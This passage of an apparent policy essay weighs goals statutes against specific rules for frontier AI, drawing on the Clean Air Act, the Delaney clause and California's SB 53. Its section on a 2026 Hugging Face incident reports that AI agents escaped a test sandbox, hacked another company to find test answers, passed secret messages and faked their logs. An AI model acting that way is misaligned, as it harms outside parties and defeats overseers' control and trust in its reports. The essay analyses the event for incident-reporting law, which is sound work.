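He divides statutes by what the legislature itself decides. A rules statute states what people may and may not do. A goals statute sets an aim and authorises someone else to choose the controls that will achieve it. In a medieval city with foul air, a law against burning coal or keeping pigs would be a rules statute. A law that let a commissioner regulate fuels and trades until soot and smell fell to generally acceptable levels would be a goals statute, because pig owners would not know whether they could keep their pigs until the commissioner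 decided.

The distinction between goals statutes and rules statutes differs a little from the one between rules and standards. A goals statute can set an exact goal, such as a maximum concentration of a pollutant in a city's air by a certain date, without specifying what each factory must do. A rules statute can be loosely worded. A ban on "unreasonable" emissions may work as a rule where everyone knows which emissions are normal, because the official applies that shared measure rather than his own judgment. Where customs are unsettled, the same words leave the choice to him. Frontier AI is closer to the unsettled case. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", but there may not be much consensus on danger thresholds.

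In the 1970 Act, Congress promised Americans healthy air within the decade. It gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states many mandatory tasks with deadlines, but the only emission limit it set itself was for new cars. Citizens had a right to clean air that no polluter had a duty to provide. Schoenbrod compares this to telling the tax commissioner to raise enough money for federal needs "with an adequate margin of safety", without setting any tax rates.

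Article 55 of the EU AI Act fits his description of a goals statute quite well, because it requires providers to mitigate systemic risk and leaves the Commission to judge how they should do so. California's law is odder, because it lets companies choose the safety controls that will bind them.

### Credit without the cost

The Senate passed its version of the 1970 Act 73 to 0, and the House passed its version 375 to 1. Schoenbrod thinks Congress could agree so easily because the text avoided the question of who would pay. One House member, William Fitts Ryan, objected that the bill was "too noncontroversial" to be effective, but nobody replied.

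A legislator could vote for the goal of healthy air, then oppose the controls when they reached his own district. New York's congressional delegation joined the overwhelming support for the Act, but fought the city's clean-air plan when it called for tolls on certain bridges to subsidise public transport. Only one member publicly supported any of the tolls, and those were on bridges that didn't connect with his district. If Congress had written the tolls or the emission limits into the Act, its members would have had to defend the costs along with the benefits.

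SB 53 has a milder form of the same problem. In the Act's opening findings, which AGORA reproduces, the California legislature declares that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but no operative section requires due care. The legislature also finds that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily. A legislator can therefore take credit for acting against catastrophic risk even though the Act's main duty mostly holds large companies to a practice they had already adopted. However, the same finding gives the Act's purpose as transparency, so California promised much less than Congress did in 1970.

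Schoenbrod doubted that legislators would give up such a useful device on their own. He suggested that courts might revive the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional principle that Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to others. In *Is the Clean Air Act Unconstitutional?*, Cass Sunstein, another law professor, argues that better work by agencies and a new approach to judicial review would make a revival unnecessary. They disagree about whether the problem is delegation itself or how agencies and courts have handled it.

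### Ambiguity as a way to reach agreement

Legislators can also avoid a choice by using wording that each side can read its own way. Grundfest and Pritchard (2002), in *Statutes with Multiple Personality Disorders*, treat this as a deliberate technique. If a text credibly supports two inconsistent readings, opponents can vote for the same bill and both tell their supporters that they won. Both claims stay believable as long as courts disagree about what the text means.

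Judges have methods for finding a single meaning in an unclear statute, but legislators, their staff and lobbyists know those methods and can draft text that stays ambiguous despite them. Some judges may also like vague wording because it gives them more discretion. Grundfest and Pritchard see no theoretical reason why legislators or judges should usually prevail, so they looked for a statute on which to test the question.

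They chose the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which Congress passed to discourage weak fraud suits by investors. The Act requires a plaintiff to allege facts that give rise to a "strong inference" that the defendant acted with the required state of mind. During the bill's passage, key figures on opposite sides described the phrase inconsistently. Federal trial judges then had to apply it with no controlling precedent.

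Perino (2006), in *Law, Ideology, and Strategy in Judicial Decision Making*, found that their early readings fell into distinct liberal and conservative positions, and that an intermediate one emerged later. The appeals courts split as well. The Harvard Law Review's note on the case, *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2007), observes that Congress had wanted uniformity and got "disarray". Courts could read the same two words of the statute differently for more than eleven years, until the Supreme Court settled the matter in June 2007 by holding that the inference must be "cogent" and at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

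A statute may be unclear even if no one wanted it to be. *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator*, an essay on the website Law & Liberty, explains that clarity takes time, that each extra hour of drafting adds less of it, and that legislators stop when they have more valuable uses for their time. More drafting help would address that problem, but legislators who had agreed to a text only because it was vague might reject a clearer one.

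The state AI laws can be read in conflicting ways. A safety campaigner could tell her supporters that the "compliant" framework SB 53 requires must contain serious thresholds, while a company lawyer could tell his client that it need only address ten headings. This disagreement might last longer than the one over securities fraud, because investors' many suits gave judges repeated chances to interpret the phrase, but only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, and only from a handful of companies.

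### Who is in the room afterwards

Schoenbrod draws on Louis Jaffe, an administrative lawyer who argued that when legislators delegate broadly, political disputes move to less visible bodies that are reluctant to decide anything controversial. Under the Clean Air Act, many disputes moved to state hearings on plans for meeting the air standards. Senator Edmund Muskie, the Act's chief author, had expected citizens to make policy choices at these hearings, but the hearings often depended on obscure technical questions, and few public groups could afford the experts. The National Commission on Air Quality found that industry had more influence on the plans than public interest groups did.

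Companies may welcome a complicated federal process. The railway industry sued the EPA to bring more railway noise under federal regulation, because federal rules would displace state and city rules.

The same thing could easily happen with frontier AI. Few people outside the companies can argue about how to draw out a model's hidden abilities, and fewer still can do so unpaid through months of consultation. Newspapers could much more easily report a vote on whether companies may release a model that outperforms trained virologists. But companies lobby legislatures too, and the Commission's finding, which concerns one kind of hearing, doesn't show that industry would have had less influence over emission limits if Congress had written them.

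Environmental groups still came to prefer detailed statutes. *Detail and Delegation*, an article on a later round of Clean Air Act amendments, reports that they opposed President Bush's proposal partly because it would have left the EPA too much discretion. A Senate committee's rival amendments ran to over 400 pages, with a 700-page report explaining them. Ordinary voters may find a statute that long no easier to follow than a technical hearing.

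### A duty that people can obey and prosecutors can prove

Clean Air Act limits often varied from one factory to the next. Each limit depended on a series of measurements, weather models and estimates, and a company that could discredit one of them might get a softer limit. Schoenbrod argues that this encouraged companies to contest enforcement at every stage, since a company that complied early might see its competitors win easier terms. In one case, the defendant asked to see the plan on which the charge was based. The EPA couldn't produce the documents, dropped the suit and agreed to a settlement that awarded the defendant its legal fees.

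A rule that Congress applies to a whole industry gives companies less to argue about. Schoenbrod also thinks it carries more moral weight, because people see a breach of a general rule as wrongdoing and a breach of an individually tailored limit as a policy dispute. Company-written frameworks are about as individually tailored as limits can be. A developer that breaks a promise in a strict framework can truthfully say that it was still more careful than a rival whose framework promised less, but it couldn't say that if the same limit applied to both.

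### Writing the actual bill

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, made a more practical case for detail in 2025. He argued that too many AI policy proposals never become text a legislator could vote on. He wanted researchers to draft the bill themselves, with numbers, a named office and a mechanism, or at least write a paper concrete enough for congressional drafters to turn into one. For example, he wanted a proposal to tell the Department of Energy to hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on the location of all H100 and A100 chips, two Nvidia models used for AI, rather than only suggest that the government could require owners of advanced AI chips to register their location.

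His main reason is that politicians are extremely busy and will move on to something easier if they have to work out the details themselves. Drafting also exposes problems that a literature review would miss. While writing its own model bill, CAIP had to decide where to put a new safety office. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said the institute didn't want an enforcement role, so CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office.

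This argument is about proposals, though, and only partly supports specific statutes. A bill can name an office, give it a budget and still leave it to write all the safety rules. A bill can also set a number without a good reason for it. Green-Lowe cites a suggested ban on autonomous weapons lighter than 400 grams, a figure that seems to come from an 1868 declaration about exploding bullets. A designer might be able to build the same weapon at 300 grams. He also admits that CAIP, which wanted developers to carry insurance, never satisfactorily settled how much they should carry.

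CAIP's model legislation, first published in 2024, shows that even a drafter who wants to fix a great deal in the statute will leave some decisions to a regulator. It would have created a federal agency for frontier AI and sorted systems into four levels of concern, with medium concern starting at 10^24 operations of training compute. Developers would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. The bill listed what the agency should consider when scoring an application, but the agency would have written the criteria and updated them at least once a year. The bill also created a category of systems too dangerous for anyone to build, but let the agency set the threshold.

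The bill also let the agency's head change the technical definitions by regulation, including the definition of a developer that uses large amounts of compute. CAIP said this was because today's technical approaches might be outdated in two years and irrelevant in five. So the bill fixed who must ask permission, for what and from whom, while the agency decided what would qualify for a permit. Schoenbrod describes goals statutes as making companies seek permission for what they intend to do, and rules statutes as forbidding certain conduct and allowing the rest. By that test, the bill is largely a goals statute.

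### One requirement drafted two ways

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its danger thresholds and mitigations. A more specific clause could look like the illustration below, which comes from no bill and uses fictional tests and figures.

> A large frontier developer shall give a frontier model the State Biology Test, with the model's safeguards off, within the 30 days before deploying it. If the model answers at least 120 of the 200 questions correctly, the developer shall report the score to the Office of Emergency Services within 72 hours. The developer shall not deploy the model until the model, with its safeguards on, refuses at least 990 of the 1,000 requests in the State Misuse Set.

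The biology test would be a set of unpublished questions about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. The misuse set would contain requests that a safe model should refuse.

| | SB 53 as enacted | Illustrative specific clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the content | The developer chooses the test, the danger threshold and the safeguards | The legislature sets the pass marks, the deadlines and the consequence; whoever writes the questions decides how hard they are |
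| What would prove a breach | A framework that omits thresholds or mitigations, or evidence that the developer departed from its own framework | A missing test, a late report, or a score of 120 or more followed by a release without the required refusals |
| What could go wrong | The developer sets a lenient or vague threshold and follows it faithfully | The score doesn't track real danger, the questions leak, the developer tests half-heartedly, or the clause delays a harmless model |

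Suppose a model answers 131 questions correctly and its developer releases it the next day with no new safeguards. Under the specific clause, the attorney general has to show the score, the release date and the absence of a passing refusal result. Under SB 53, she has to start with the developer's framework. If the developer promised extra safeguards above 120, her case is nearly as simple. If it promised only that senior staff would weigh the score with other evidence, she has to show that they didn't. SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because exact ones make them easier to prosecute.

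The specific clause has flaws too, because it can miss dangerous models. A model that scores 119 is exempt from the extra safeguards even if it is just as dangerous as one that scores 120. A model could also do badly on laboratory questions and still help an attacker in some way the test doesn't cover. And the clause as drafted doesn't forbid a developer from prompting the model carelessly to get a low score.

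The legislature would still have to delegate some power to keep the test useful. Developers can train their models on any questions printed in the statute, so the questions have to stay secret. Somebody then has to write, guard and replace them, and that person can tighten or loosen the law by changing how hard they are. The legislature could limit this power by replacing the figure of 120 with a human comparison, such as the median score of 30 trained virologists on the same questions. Easier questions would then raise the virologists' score as well as the model's. Legislators would still decide what level of capability is too high, and specialists would maintain the test.

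### What legislators would need to know

Schoenbrod argues that legislators needn't do the technical work, in response to the usual objection that they don't understand the subject well enough to choose. Under his scheme, the EPA would study the problem and propose emission limits, Congress would enact them, and the EPA would interpret and enforce them. Congress would start with a few large sources, such as power plants and cars, and leave smaller ones to the states. The EPA could issue temporary emergency orders if it discovered an acute danger.

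He also thinks scientific uncertainty strengthens the case for a legislature. When the evidence can't settle how strict a limit should be, someone has to judge how much risk is worth how much money, and voters never elected the agency's scientists to do that. A legislature can openly compromise on a figure, while an agency has to justify its figure with analysis that a court may find fault with. If nobody knows where the danger starts, delegating the question won't answer it, although a specialist body may be better placed to learn the answer later.

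The analogy with AI is weaker on measurement. Scientists in 1970 disagreed about how much harm a gram of sulphur dioxide did, but they could measure emissions in grams, and Schoenbrod could say of rough emission limits that "they press in the right direction". A score on a biology test doesn't measure harm, since the same ability might help a vaccine researcher, and the score also depends partly on how hard the tester tried. Legislators who set the danger line at 120 would be guessing at what to measure as well as where to set the limit. Schoenbrod confined his conclusion to air pollution and only hoped that others would consider it in other fields.

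Some conduct is easy to check even when the danger it guards against is hard to measure. A legislature could require every large developer to give an outside evaluator at least 30 days with a model before release, or require two people to approve any copying of its weights, without knowing which test score indicates catastrophic danger. California's law leaves both matters to the developer.

California already has a small version of Schoenbrod's arrangement, in which the Department of Technology gives yearly advice on SB 53's definitions. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law applies to them, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered. The legislature could ask the department for the same kind of advice on safety measures, then vote on its recommendations.

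## Whether fixed detail goes out of date

A figure in a statute stays in force until the legislature changes it, but some figures go out of date much faster than others. Critics of specific AI statutes want to keep figures out of them because AI changes within months. A 15-day reporting deadline, however, will make about as much sense in 2030 as it does now. A figure that stands in for something harder to measure, as training compute does for danger, can stop tracking it while the wording of the statute stays the same.

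### The 10^26 threshold

The figure of 10^26 operations began as a placeholder. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report to the federal government, and set 10^26 operations as the test until the department did so. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, notes that SB 1047, the California safety bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have since put the same figure into law.

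No publicly known model had used that much compute in 2023, so the threshold applied only to the next generation of models. Compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. The paper's main concern is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

Better training methods weaken the link between compute and capability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year. After t years, matching a model that once took 10^26 operations would take

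10^26 / 2^t

operations. After three years that comes to 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the American threshold. About four months later it drops below 10^25, so the model would escape the EU's presumption of systemic risk as well.

Cheaper hardware causes the opposite problem. As more companies can afford a 10^26 run, the law starts to cover models well behind the frontier. SB 1047's drafters tried a remedy for each problem, though never both at once. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024, which would have included newer models that needed less compute. The final version dropped that test and covered a model only if its training had also cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded models that were cheap to train. SB 53 has neither test. Its $500 million revenue threshold exempts small companies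 from the heavier duties, which has some of the same effect as a cost test, but nothing in the Act covers a highly capable model trained with little compute.

SB 53 counts the computation used in every stage of training but not the computation a model uses to answer questions, although models can now solve much harder problems if they work on them for longer. The Act also seems to miss a company that heavily retrains someone else's frontier model, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 had a separate, lower threshold for this case, set at 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of $10 million.

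Kyla Guru of Anthropic, an AI developer, questioned the threshold too, at a California hearing in August. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), records her saying that a non-frontier model had been involved when the company's models broke into outside organisations during tests, and asking whether the threshold should come down. A lower threshold would cover more such models, but also many harmless ones, and it would go out of date in the same way.

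Compute is also harder for outsiders to check than its supporters suggest, because companies with closed models rarely publish how much they used. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### If the law had named a benchmark

A legislature could name a capability test instead of using compute as a proxy. SWE-bench Verified would have been an obvious choice in early 2025. It contains 500 real bugs from open-source software projects, and a model solves one by writing a fix that passes automated checks. Developers reported their scores on it in nearly every major release.

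OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark in February 2026. The technology news site The Decoder reported two reasons in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs.

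The legislature received SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect in January 2026. If it had named SWE-bench Verified, that clause would have been in force for less than eight weeks when OpenAI abandoned the test.

The faulty checks could have made the law better at detecting memorisation than skill, as well as making it out of date. They affect at least 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly could score at most about 84%. If the statute had required extra safeguards at 90%, a highly skilled model might never have triggered them, while one that had memorised the expected answers could have.

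This is a strong argument against naming a particular public test, but a weaker one against fixing a level of capability. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 referred to "benchmarks commonly used" to measure the best models, so its wording could have stopped covering SWE-bench Verified once that test was no longer commonly used. But the wording would also have been less certain, because two developers could disagree about which benchmarks were common.

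### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to their test. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident did not meet the Act's threshold.

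Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, test the incident against each branch of the definition of a critical safety incident. They are less certain than Snow. Three of the four branches require actual harm on a scale that nobody has reported here:

- **Stolen or altered weights.** Nobody has reported an injury, so this branch wouldn't apply even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights.
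- **A catastrophic risk that materialises.** The break-in looks like a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which the Act names, but it came nowhere near the Act's thresholds for casualties or damage.
- **Loss of control.** OpenAI arguably lost control of the agents, though the Act doesn't define the term. It wouldn't matter here, because this branch also requires death or bodily injury.

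The remaining branch, deception of the developer, requires no injury. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, has since reported that an independent investigation found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue, but the agents would still have to have deceived OpenAI, and done so to defeat its controls.

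The branch also excludes tests designed to provoke the behaviour in question. That exclusion probably doesn't apply here, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to find out whether the agents would deceive the company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly than it is worded, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

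Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest part to satisfy, because the harm was small and far from mass casualties. One could reply that agents that attack a real company without being told to have shown exactly the kind of conduct the Act is meant to prevent. The Act provides no measure for deciding between these views.

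An earlier draft of SB 53 would probably have settled the question. The table compares the enacted text with the version in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that July.

| Reportable event | Draft of July 2025 | Enacted text | Would the draft have covered the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to, changes to or theft of model weights | No injury needed | Death or bodily injury needed | Only if the agents reached such weights |
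| Catastrophic risk that materialises | More than 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to "rights in money or property" | Death or bodily injury | Probably, since Hugging Face bore real costs |
| Deception of the developer | Outside a test designed to provoke it | The same, and it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Quite possibly, given the faked logs |

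The draft was as specific as the law that replaced it, but its loss-of-control branch counted financial damage as well as physical injury. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made "to address opposition concerns", one of which limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) also transcribes that month's hearing, where Bauer-Kahan explained that the bill was back before her committee because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor.

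So the bargain is mainly why the Act didn't cover this early warning. The drafters had foreseen autonomous cyberattacks, since the Act names them, and developments in AI had not made its wording obsolete in the ten months after the governor signed it. The legislature had set the level of harm too high to cover an early warning. An equally exact rule could have covered one, for instance by requiring a report whenever a developer's model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers.

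Vaguer wording didn't help much either. The deception branch leaves the most to judgment, and officials seem to have paid it little attention. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing, describes the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits deception. Bauer-Kahan also left it out when listing the Act's conditions at the hearing.

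Specificity is partly to blame for the gap persisting, because the Office of Emergency Services had no power to add a category of incident once it saw the problem. New York and Illinois had copied the definition, so all three laws have the same gap. Arnold and Llerena want legislatures to require reports before anyone is harmed, and to give agencies a narrow power to refine the list of reportable incidents as they learn which events matter.

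Some Californian officials deny that there was a gap. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reading of the enacted text, but an undated press release on the California State Senate website had given "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. Someone who read only the release would have expected the Hugging Face break-in to count. OpenAI has since asked for the law to cover models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

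### Car emissions and food additives

Congress has put fixed technical detail into environmental and food law for decades, and two well-known examples aged very differently. One is the set of car-emission limits in the 1970 Clean Air Act, which Schoenbrod noted as an exception in a statute made mostly of goals. Section 202 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year than the 1970 standards allowed. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90% from 1971 levels by the 1976 model year. Carmakers did not yet have the technology to meet these limits, and Congress intended the deadlines to force them to develop it.

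The manufacturers missed the deadlines. The Act let the EPA suspend each one for a year if manufacturers had tried in good faith and the technology wasn't available. The agency refused at first, but a federal appeals court sent the decision back in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), and the EPA then granted the delay. Congress postponed the deadlines in 1974, the EPA granted another suspension, and Congress postponed them again in 1977.

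| Pollutant | Limit after a 90% cut | Original model year | Model year in which it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams per mile | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams per mile | 1975 | 1981, with temporary waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams per mile | 1976 | Phased in from 1994 |

Congress also weakened the nitrogen oxide limit itself. The 1977 amendments set it at 1.0 gram per mile for 1981, and Congress did not restore the stricter limit until 1990.

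Even so, the limits changed how companies built cars. Most new American models had catalytic converters by 1975, under interim standards that the EPA set when it granted the delays. Congress had misjudged how soon engineers could meet the targets, but the targets remained useful because a gram of carbon monoxide was the same in 1981 as in 1970. The Act also let carmakers choose the technology, so better converters didn't make the law obsolete.

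The Delaney clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958, forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. A parallel clause of 1960 covers colourings. Neither contains a numerical limit that could be adjusted, or an exception for tiny doses. The lack of an exception made some sense when nobody could say what dose of a carcinogen was safe and chemists could detect only fairly large traces.

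Chemists later learned to find residues thousands of times smaller, so the same wording applied much more widely. The FDA tried to allow two dyes after estimating that their lifetime cancer risks were at most one in 19 billion (Orange No. 17) and one in nine million (Red No. 19). In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that the risks were trivial but held that the clause did not allow an exception.

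Congress was reluctant to change the clause but willing to work around it. When the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977 after studies in rats, Congress suspended the ban within months and required a warning label instead. Congress didn't move pesticide residues out of the clause until 1996, when it put them under a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The clause still applies to additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of another dye, Red No. 3, because it caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism didn't occur in humans.

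Supporters of the clause can answer that it was meant to work this way. It stopped officials from weighing a cancer risk against a manufacturer's profits, and it spared them an argument about safe doses that science couldn't yet settle. But it also stopped them from using better science when it became available.

A compute threshold resembles the Delaney clause more than the car limits, because improvements in technique change what it covers without anyone deciding that they should. However, a legislature can change the threshold more easily than the clause, because the threshold is a number. A test score like SWE-bench's is more likely to go out of date than either, since the test itself can stop being a valid measure. The car limits are a better model for duties such as a minimum period of access for outside evaluators, because the unit of measurement stays the same and only the right number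 of days is in doubt.

### Ways to keep fixed detail current

Snow told the August hearing that SB 53 can evolve with the technology. The Act relies for this on yearly advice from the Department of Technology, which is a fairly weak mechanism. The legislature keeps full control, but it must pass another bill to change anything. The advice concerns only which models and developers the Act covers, so the department has no duty to examine the definition of a critical safety incident, the part of the Act that failed in July.

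The July 2025 draft would have allowed the attorney general to redefine "covered developer" by regulation from 2027. If he didn't, the definition in the statute would have stayed in force. He could not have added companies well behind the frontier without a new statute. The legislature removed the power to redefine the term in the same round of amendments that narrowed the incident definition.

The EU gives its executive more freedom. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold and add to the benchmarks and indicators used alongside it. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. This can be quick once the Commission has written a text, but elected members can only accept or reject it.

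Agencies in the United States are often slow to make rules. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) collects estimates that range from six months to more than four years, with averages of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the FDA. California passed SB 53 in less than nine months. This comparison makes legislatures look faster than they are, because SB 53 built on a year of work on SB 1047 and most bills never pass. Still, an agency without a fast procedure may be no quicker than a determined legislature. An agency can skip the usual public consultation for "good cause", such as an urgent threat to national security, and a statute can provide a shorter procedure from the start.

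Some states require the legislature to approve agency rules. In Florida, a rule likely to cost more than $1 million over five years can't take effect until the legislature ratifies it. This comes close to what Schoenbrod wanted, because specialists write the detail and elected members have to vote for it. It is also slow, since the rule must go through the agency's procedure and then wait for the legislature to take it up. A company can block the rule by keeping it from reaching a vote, whereas under the EU procedure the rule would take effect if legislators did nothing.

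A statute can also refer to a standard that someone else keeps up to date. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite federal law, which defines a "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, including future editions. Federal agencies have less freedom because a regulation must name a particular version of a standard. The method is fast and takes up almost none of the legislature's time, but it gives control to whoever writes the standard, and frontier AI does not yet have an equivalent of the pharmacopoeia.

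A sunset clause sets a date on which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. This forces a vote on outdated detail, which a yearly recommendation can't do. But it does nothing before the expiry date, and it puts the sound parts of the law at risk too. In 2015, Congress gave companies ten years of legal protection for sharing information about cyber threats. The protection lapsed at the end of September 2025 during a dispute over the federal budget, and Congress didn't revive it until November. A frontier AI law could limit that danger by applying the clause only to its technical figures and keeping the old ones in force until the legislature votes on new ones, but legislators could then avoid the vote, as they can with a yearly recommendation.

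## Whether delegated detail gets written

An agency or standards body can keep a law's technical detail current only if it first writes that detail. Some never do, and many finish years late. The best evidence comes from American environmental and financial law, because government auditors and law firms have counted the rules that regulators completed.

### Hazardous air pollutants from 1970 to 1990

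Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covers air pollutants that can cause cancer, birth defects or other serious illness, mostly near their source. Congress wrote it in 1970, as part of the Act that Schoenbrod criticised for setting goals without choosing the controls. Congress told the head of the EPA to list each pollutant that, in his judgment, might contribute to deaths or serious illness. Once he listed a pollutant, he had 180 days to propose emission limits and another 180 to make them final. The limits had to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health".

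The Senate committee that drafted the section expected it to cover only a few substances. It named asbestos, cadmium, mercury and beryllium as candidates and called its definition of "hazardous" relatively restrictive (Graham, *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, 1985). Environmental groups later pressed the EPA to apply the section much more widely, to industrial chemicals that cause cancer.

The list stayed short anyway. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified in 1983 that the EPA had listed seven substances, set limits for four of them, and was studying 37 more (*EPA's Progress in Regulating Hazardous Air Pollutants*, 1983). The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that by 1990 the EPA had listed eight and finished limits for seven. Cadmium, one of the committee's four original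 examples, was not on the list.

### Too much discretion or too strict a duty

One explanation is that Congress gave the EPA too much freedom. In *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*, Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992) contrast the agency's "great discretion" with its record of regulating seven substances in two decades. The 180-day deadlines started only when the EPA listed a pollutant, so it could avoid them by not listing any. GAO found that the delays were partly due to policy shifts and to uncertainty about how much scientific evidence the agency needed.

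John Dwyer, a law professor at Berkeley, blamed the duty itself in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990). In his view, the section demanded more protection than any agency could deliver, so it was "more symbolic than functional", a phrase Giovinazzo quotes in a later article on the Act. Legislators could vote to protect health regardless of cost and leave the EPA to work out what the cost would be.

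The difficulty was that scientists could not identify a safe dose for many carcinogens, and the EPA itself held that any exposure carried some risk. An "ample margin of safety" could therefore mean no emissions at all, which would force some factories to close. *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, written 16 years after the section passed, points out that this encouraged the EPA to be cautious about listing chemicals, because it had to regulate any it listed. Some environmentalists were ready to accept limits based on the best available technology if the EPA would list more chemicals.

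Graham also blames the design. He thinks reasonably well-intentioned officials responded to it by demanding too much proof before listing a chemical, putting off decisions on clear carcinogens, and quietly considering costs although the law did not clearly allow it. He proposed longer deadlines and an explicit power to weigh costs against benefits. The EPA partly funded his work, and his article largely excuses the agency's staff.

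In 1987, when the section was almost 17 years old, a federal appeals court removed some of the difficulty in a case about vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic. It held that "safe" did not mean free of all risk. The EPA had to decide what level was safe without considering cost, but could consider cost when deciding how much stricter than that to make the standard.

These explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. The strict duty gave officials a reason to avoid listing, and they had the discretion to do so. A frontier AI law could combine the two in the same way if it banned the release of any model that an agency had designated as posing a catastrophic risk, however small, and left designation to the agency's discretion. Officials who thought the ban excessive for most models could then designate very few.

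### The list of 189

In 1990 Congress changed both the duty and the discretion. It put 189 pollutants into the statute and told the EPA to regulate the industries that emitted them. It also replaced the health-based limits with a method based on technology:

1. The EPA sorts the sources of pollution into categories, such as petroleum refineries. A major source is one that emits at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several together.
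2. It finds out what the cleanest plants in the category already achieve. For existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12%, or of the best five if the category has fewer than 30 plants. New plants must match the best-controlled similar one.
3. Some years later, it checks whether the remaining risk to health justifies a tighter limit.

Officials no longer had to prove what dose was safe before acting. They could measure emissions from working plants, and no company could call that level impossible when its competitors had already achieved it.

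By the Congressional Research Service's count, the EPA has since issued standards for more than 230 categories of source. But Congress had wanted the whole programme finished by 2000, and the agency took much longer. Small sources such as dry cleaners produced about a third of toxic emissions in 2002, yet by 2006 the EPA had completed only 16 of 70 standards for them, according to Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006). The EPA had also failed to review the list of pollutants as the Act required. Since 1990, it has removed four substances from the list and added one.

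The small sources offer a test of Dwyer's explanation. Congress let the EPA base standards for these sources on generally available technology, which is easier to justify than an ample margin of safety, but the agency still fell behind. GAO reported that the agency gave air toxics a lower priority than other kinds of air pollution. An achievable duty helps, but it doesn't guarantee staff or attention. After the Sierra Club sued, a federal court set the EPA a timetable for the remaining standards.

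The 1990 method would be harder to use for frontier AI. With five to ten developers, the "best five" could be the whole industry, and safeguards are harder to measure than emissions.

### Defaults that take effect by themselves

In hazardous-waste law, Congress had already tried a stronger remedy for delay. A 1976 statute told the EPA to write its main rules by April 1978, but the agency issued them between 1980 and 1983. Congress responded in 1984 with amendments so detailed that *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* compares them to a package of agency regulations. They set 76 deadlines, eight of which came with a "hammer", a default rule written into the statute that takes effect automatically if the agency is late.

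GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988) counted the results up to April 1988.

| | Deadlines passed | Action completed | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a default | 4 | 3 | 75% |
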